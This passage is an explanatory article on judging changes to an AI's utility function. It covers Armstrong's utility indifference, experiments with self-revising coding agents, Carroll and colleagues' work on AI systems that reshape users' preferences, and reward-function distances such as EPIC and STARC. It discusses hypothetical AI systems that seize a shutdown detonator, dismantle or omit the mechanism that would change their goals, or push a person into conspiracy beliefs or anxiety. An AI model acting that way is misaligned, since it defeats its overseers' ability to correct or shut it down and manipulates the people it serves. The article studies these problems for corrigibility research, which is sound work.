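A more modest version of the idea allows for many missing comparisons. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models comparisons as an incomplete ranking of people's combined mental and physical states, and argues that this fits common intuitions about changes in psychological identity over time. An incomplete ranking may be enough to make a decision. If every engineer's rate were between 1.5 and 4, they would all favour the mixed future, although they would still disagree about whether keeping u was better than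 changing to v. The rates of 2.5 and 0.8 are too far apart for such agreement, and u and v don't rule out either rate.

### Compensation for the change

The rules so far are for judging whether a change is worth making. Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, is instead meant to give an agent no reason to cause the change or prevent it. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with a person who holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns against humanity. The system would have a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong therefore adds a constant to the utility of every future in which the explosives go off, so that the system expects the same utility whether they go off or not. Designers can do this without understanding the rest of the utility function.

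Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extends the method to a change of utility function. When a signal tells the agent to switch from u to v, its new utility function becomes:

v − E[v if the switch happens] + E[u if the switch fails]

The method subtracts the first expectation, which is the utility the agent expects under v, and adds the second, which is the utility it would have expected under u. For the paperclip machine these are 50 and 100, so the method adds 50 to v. A future with 50 staples then scores 100, the same as a future in which the machine keeps u and makes 100 paperclips. Adding a constant does not change preferences, so after the switch the machine makes staples just as it would without the constant.

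The switch must have a tiny chance of failing, for example because a random event blocks the signal. Otherwise the second expectation would refer to something impossible. Armstrong proves that, under this arrangement, the agent acts purely on u before the switch and purely on v afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or blocking the switch.

The agent plans as if the switch were certain to fail. Suppose the machine can make 60 paperclips tonight or wait and make 100 tomorrow, and the switch is due at midnight. A machine that used current-utility evaluation would make the 60 tonight. The indifferent machine waits, because 100 is better than 60 if the switch fails. The switch then almost certainly happens, and the machine makes no paperclips.

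The constant depends on the score the machine expects after the switch, not on what staples are worth. If the machine were worse at making staples and expected to make only 5, the constant would be 95, and 5 staples would score the same as 100 paperclips, so the method would treat a staple as worth 20 paperclips instead of 2. If a programmer wrote the new function as 4v, the machine would expect 200 under it, and the constant would be −100. The method works with any choice of units because it adjusts the constant until the two futures score the same. It assumes that the change is neutral, so it can't be used to judge whether the change is a good idea. Measured by u alone, the change is still a loss of 100 paperclips.

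This is an advantage for the original purpose, because an engineer who wants to correct the machine's goal needs the machine not to resist, and does not need to know how many paperclips a staple is worth. Armstrong acknowledges other drawbacks. An indifferent agent has no reason to protect the mechanism that would change its goals, so it might dismantle it for raw materials or build other agents that lack it. It would also sacrifice anything it may value after the switch for a tiny gain beforehand. For example, the paperclip machine would ruin tomorrow's supply of staple wire to make one more paperclip today.

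### The premise that each rule adds

Each of these rules depends on a premise that someone could reject without being wrong about what the machine prefers, before or after the change. The normalisation rules assume that both functions should have the same spread over some chosen list of futures. Anchoring assumes that certain outcomes matter as much as they did before. Harsanyi's method relies on a particular observer's view of what it would be like to be each agent, and Armstrong's constant assumes that the change should count as neutral.

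A premise may still be reasonable for a given purpose, such as making a machine easier to correct or keeping one moral theory from dominating every decision. The exact rate does not always matter, since any premise that makes a staple worth between one and six paperclips favours the mixed future.

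## Standards that need no common scale

An observer can assess a change of goal without deciding how many paperclips a staple is worth under u and v. The observer can judge the machine by a third utility function, look for outcomes that u and v rank the same way, or measure how far apart the two functions are. Each method gives a definite result, but none gives a net loss for u and v together.

### Judging the machine by its owner's objective

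Suppose the factory's owner cares only about income and earns 2 cents from each paperclip and 3 cents from each staple. The machine can again make 100 paperclips, 50 staples, or a mixture of 60 paperclips and 40 staples. The mixture would earn the most, 240 cents. A machine with u makes only paperclips and earns 200 cents, so the owner loses 40 cents. A machine with v makes only staples and earns 150 cents, so the owner loses 90 cents. Changing the machine's goal from u to v therefore costs the owner 50 cents.

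All these figures are in the owner's units. The owner's prices make a staple worth one and a half paperclips, but this exchange rate is unrelated to u or v. If the price of staples rose to 5 cents, the change would earn the owner an extra 50 cents, even though u and v stayed the same.

The machine loses nothing by its own function in either case; the owner loses the 50 cents. Everitt and colleagues also measure performance by what people want from the agent, because they assume that its initial function describes what its designers want.

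*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) used an outside standard to study AI agents that could revise their stated values. In each run, the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote a program for a set task and improved it over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. Each session started from the code saved in the previous one.

Each session also began with a short statement of values for the model. Four of the statements came from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. For example, the "openness" statement told the model to prefer bold changes to small, safe ones, while the "conservation" statement told it to reuse proven approaches. For comparison, some runs had no statement and others had a placebo text of similar length on an unrelated subject.

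In the main experiment, on six tasks, every session began with the original statement. In a follow-up on one task, the model could rewrite the statement and carry the new version forward. This task, from a programming contest, was to write a program that draws a polygon under certain constraints. A separate scorer tested the final programs on 150 cases that the model had not seen. The table gives the average score over ten runs.

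| Starting values | Score with fixed values | Score with revisable values | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 | −14,685 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 | −11,346 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 | +2,155 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 | −7,303 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 | −5,945 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 | +25,307 |

The gap between the highest and lowest average scores was 60,383 points with fixed values and 20,391 with revisable values. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values, but the evidence from this test is mixed, because revision lowered the score of the values that suited the task best and raised the score of those that suited it worst.

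The scorer stayed the same throughout, so the changes in the last column are well-defined gains and losses in contest points. They don't show how good or bad the revisions were by the original values. An agent that started with conservation scored 25,307 points more on average, but it may have done so by giving up the proven approaches it had favoured in its first statement. The revised statements also became longer and more specific to the task, and nobody tested whether they would help with a different task.

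A different outside standard could reverse a verdict. With fixed values, self-transcendence had a higher average than self-enhancement on the polygon task, though the difference was not statistically significant. Self-enhancement did much better on the sliding-tile game 2048. Liang and colleagues point out that a higher score doesn't establish that a statement of values is ethically preferable or that an agent is safe.

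It is also doubtful that these revisions changed the model's utility function. The model's task stayed the same, and the values only guided choices the task left open, such as whether to replace or adjust an algorithm. The experiment therefore better illustrates how to measure a change from outside than what happens when an agent switches from valuing paperclips to valuing staples.

### People whose preferences a system can change

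An outside standard has to be one the agent can't change. Liang and colleagues kept the test cases outside the model's workspace and forbade changes to the scoring. This is harder when the standard is what a person wants, because an AI system may be able to change what the person wants. If the system could persuade its owner to care only about staples, we would have to decide whether to judge it by what the owner wanted before or after.

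*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, Bob's original reward function gives −100 if the system shows him a theory and 10 if it does nothing. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist, his new function gives 100 for a theory and −100 for doing nothing.

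In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but does nothing about it. A system could motivate him to start, but he would then hate the life of a poet. The table shows what a system should do under each standard if Bob and Derek begin with their original preferences. "Privileged" means someone has picked one function as the correct one.

| Standard | What scores each step | Show Bob the theories? | Push Derek into poetry? | Needs an exchange rate? |
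|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The function the person has at that step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Final | The function the person ends up with | Yes | Yes, until the last step | Yes, if the system affects which function that is |
| Initial | The function the person starts with | No | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts | The functions the person would have had without the system | No | Yes | Only if the person would have changed anyway |
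| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the system must leave the course of the person's preferences unaltered | No | No | Only if the person would have changed anyway |
| Myopic | The present function, for one step only | No | Yes | No |
| Privileged | The function picked as correct | Depends on the function | Depends on the function | No |
| Unanimous | Every function the person could come to have, each taken separately | No | No | No |

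The real-time standard shows why the last column matters. Over ten steps, showing Bob the theories scores −100 once and 100 nine times, for a total of 800, while leaving him alone scores 100. But if we divide his new function by 100, which doesn't change his new preferences, showing him the theories scores −91 and the system should leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such a sum assumes we can compare the evaluations of a person's different selves.

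Using only the initial function avoids this problem, but it doesn't always protect a person's preferences or suit who he becomes. Derek's original function favours a life of poetry, so the system pushes him into it and keeps him there, although he scores every later step at −10. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same standard would keep him a conspiracy theorist permanently, even if he briefly changed his mind.

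Carroll and colleagues use a third example to argue against the hope of finding a formula that separates good influence from bad. Diana is tired and wants her AI personal trainer to leave her alone, but if it nudges her into exercising, she will be energetic and glad of the nudge. The numbers are the same as in Bob's example, so a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of misleading Bob.

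### Verdicts on which the functions agree

The unanimous standard, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, has two conditions. First, a policy must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. Second, no other policy that meets the first condition can be at least as good according to every function and better according to at least one. Both conditions compare only scores from the same function, so rescaling a function doesn't change which policies qualify.

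For the paperclip machine, the mixed future is better than an idle factory by both u and v. The gain has no single size, since it is 60 by u and 40 by v. Unanimity doesn't determine whether the machine should keep u or change to v, because the two functions rank those options differently.

The two functions give the same ranking in more cases if we include lotteries. Suppose a coin toss decides between keeping u and changing to v. The expected result is 50 by u and 25 by v, while the mixed future gives 60 and 40. Both functions therefore rank the mixed future above the coin toss, although they give opposite rankings when the mixed future is compared with either certain outcome. Both also rank the mixed future above any other lottery in which the chance of keeping u is between 20 and 60 per cent.

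In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) prove that if a utility function respects every preference over lotteries that u and v share, it represents the same preferences as a weighted sum of u and v with no negative weights. Every such sum also respects all the shared preferences. Unanimity therefore rules out all other utility functions but does not determine the weights, and the choice between the three futures depends on them.

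The futures that the unanimity rule permits also depend on what counts as doing nothing. If doing nothing means leaving the factory idle, the rule permits all three futures, because each is at least as good as idleness by both functions and none is better than another by both. If it means keeping u and making 100 paperclips, the rule permits only that future, since the other two contain fewer paperclips. For the same reason, a machine already working at full capacity for v would have to keep v.

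Carroll and colleagues see this bias towards inaction as the main drawback of their proposal. Neither Bob's system nor Diana's trainer may act, because any action would score worse than inaction under one of the person's two functions. They suggest that if no action passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. It can also be hard to decide what counts as inaction. For a system that recommends either news or clickbait, they treat recommending ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

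Unanimous approval also does not guarantee that the influence is harmless. In another of their examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. A system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. His score under his original function then rises from −1 to 0. His new function penalises the anxiety and gives two units a score of −5, but it would give one unit an even lower score. Drinking two units therefore scores higher than drinking one under both functions, so the rule permits the system to make him anxious.

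The anxiety does not affect the unanimous verdict because it lowers the new function's score by the same amount however much Charlie drinks. The real-time standard counts the anxiety and favors leaving Charlie alone, but it requires comparing −5 on one function with −1 on another. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether the unanimous verdict is acceptable in this case.

### How far apart two functions are

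A distance between two utility functions, u and v, measures how much the preferences they represent differ. The distance from u to v is the same as the distance from v to u, so it can't show whether the change is a gain or a loss.

With a fixed list of outcomes, we can measure the distance between two utility functions as an angle. Durand and colleagues treat a function's scores as the coordinates of an arrow. They subtract the average score from each coordinate to remove the arbitrary constant, then scale the arrow to length 1 to remove the arbitrary unit. The angle between two arrows is 0 degrees if the functions represent the same preferences and 180 degrees if the preferences are exactly opposite.

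For the machine's three futures, the angle between u and v is about 154 degrees, and replacing v with 4v doesn't change it. But the angle does depend on which futures we include. If we add the unreachable future with 200 staples, it falls to about 136 degrees.

Durand and colleagues also explain why the angle is a natural choice. Suppose Betty gradually persuades Alice to adopt her preferences. If Alice's preferences take the shortest path to Betty's, the two should keep agreeing throughout on everything they agreed on at the start. With four or more options, the angle is the only smooth measure of distance, up to a choice of unit, that has this property and treats all options alike.

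The standardised scores look as if they could also measure gains and losses. Durand and colleagues give the following scores for two voters in an example election with three candidates.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Second voter | 0.57 | 0.22 | −0.79 |

If candidate 2 replaces candidate 1, the first voter's score rises by 0.71 and the second voter's falls by 0.35. The angle between the two voters' utilities is about 44 degrees. The length of 1 is only a convention for computing that angle, so Durand and colleagues warn against concluding that the first voter gains twice as much as the second loses, or that the second voter dislikes candidate 3 more.

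Apart from a constant factor, these are the scores that variance normalisation would give if all three candidates had equal weight. Using the scores to compare gains and losses requires Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' premise that every function should have equal influence. Measuring the angle doesn't require that premise.

For agents that act over time, researchers usually compare *reward functions*, which give a number to each step. This adds a complication, because two reward functions can look quite different and still rank all policies in the same order. According to Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, this happens in a given environment exactly when one can turn into the other through some combination of three changes:

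- **Scaling** multiplies all rewards by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** pays the agent for entering a situation and charges it for leaving, so that the payments cancel. With a discount factor of 0.9, the paperclip machine could receive 4.5 for loading the press and pay 5 for unloading it one step later. The discounted cost is also 4.5.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If half of all attempts to make a paperclip succeed, a reward of 2 for each success is worth the same on average as a reward of 1 for each attempt.

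EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Adam Gleave and others proposed in 2020, removes differences due to scaling and shaping. It adjusts both functions so that shaping no longer affects them, then calculates the correlation between their rewards over randomly chosen steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for exact opposites.

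STARC is a family of distances that removes all three differences. It replaces each reward function with a standard version that shaping and redistribution cannot alter, divides this version by its size, and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero if and only if the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the wrong function. Suppose an agent that pursues v abandons one policy for another that is at least as good by v. For the loss measured by u, Theorem 1 gives

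loss by u ≤ U × (best value by u − worst value by u) × distance

where U is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of STARC but not on the two functions. Theorem 2 gives a limit in the other direction. There is always some such switch of policy that loses at least a smaller constant, L, times the same two quantities. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

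The bracket in the formula is the range of values that policies can achieve under u, so the theorem limits the loss as a share of that range. The bound by Tětek and colleagues for slightly wrong utility functions does not, so an agent could satisfy it and still lose everything it stood to gain. EPIC has a similar weakness, because its bound depends on the overall size of the rewards, which can be enormous even when the best and worst policies differ only slightly in value. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two functions that rank all policies alike in every environment.

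*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that any distance that bounds the worst-case loss from above and below must treat two reward functions as equivalent exactly when they order policies in the same way. Such a distance cannot depend on the units of u and v, so it can't contain an exchange rate between them.

Swapping u and v in Theorem 1 leaves the distance unchanged, but the formula then limits the loss, measured by v, from switches that are better according to u. This limit is a share of v's range, so the same distance gives one limit in paperclips and another in staples.

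Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation with the actual loss from optimising the wrong function was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. A simulated robot-arm task was too large for exact calculation, so they estimated the distances by sampling. The estimates put four reward functions in the expected order of similarity to the true one. But a function that differed from the true one only by potential shaping, and should have been at distance 0, had an estimated distance of 0.90.

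With the version of STARC in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all reward functions are close to 0.5 apart, so a distance of 0.5 doesn't mean that two functions are half alike. STARC also uses the same discount factor for both functions, so it doesn't cover a machine that becomes more patient.

Even an exact distance describes the worst case, and the agent may not cause that much loss. The factory's owner, who earns 2 cents per paperclip and 3 per staple, has a utility function about 50 degrees from u. A function that gives 0 to the paperclip future, 50 to the mixed one and 40 to the staple one is further from the owner's, at about 83 degrees. But a machine with this function would choose the mixed future and cost the owner nothing, while a machine with u would cost the owner 40 cents.
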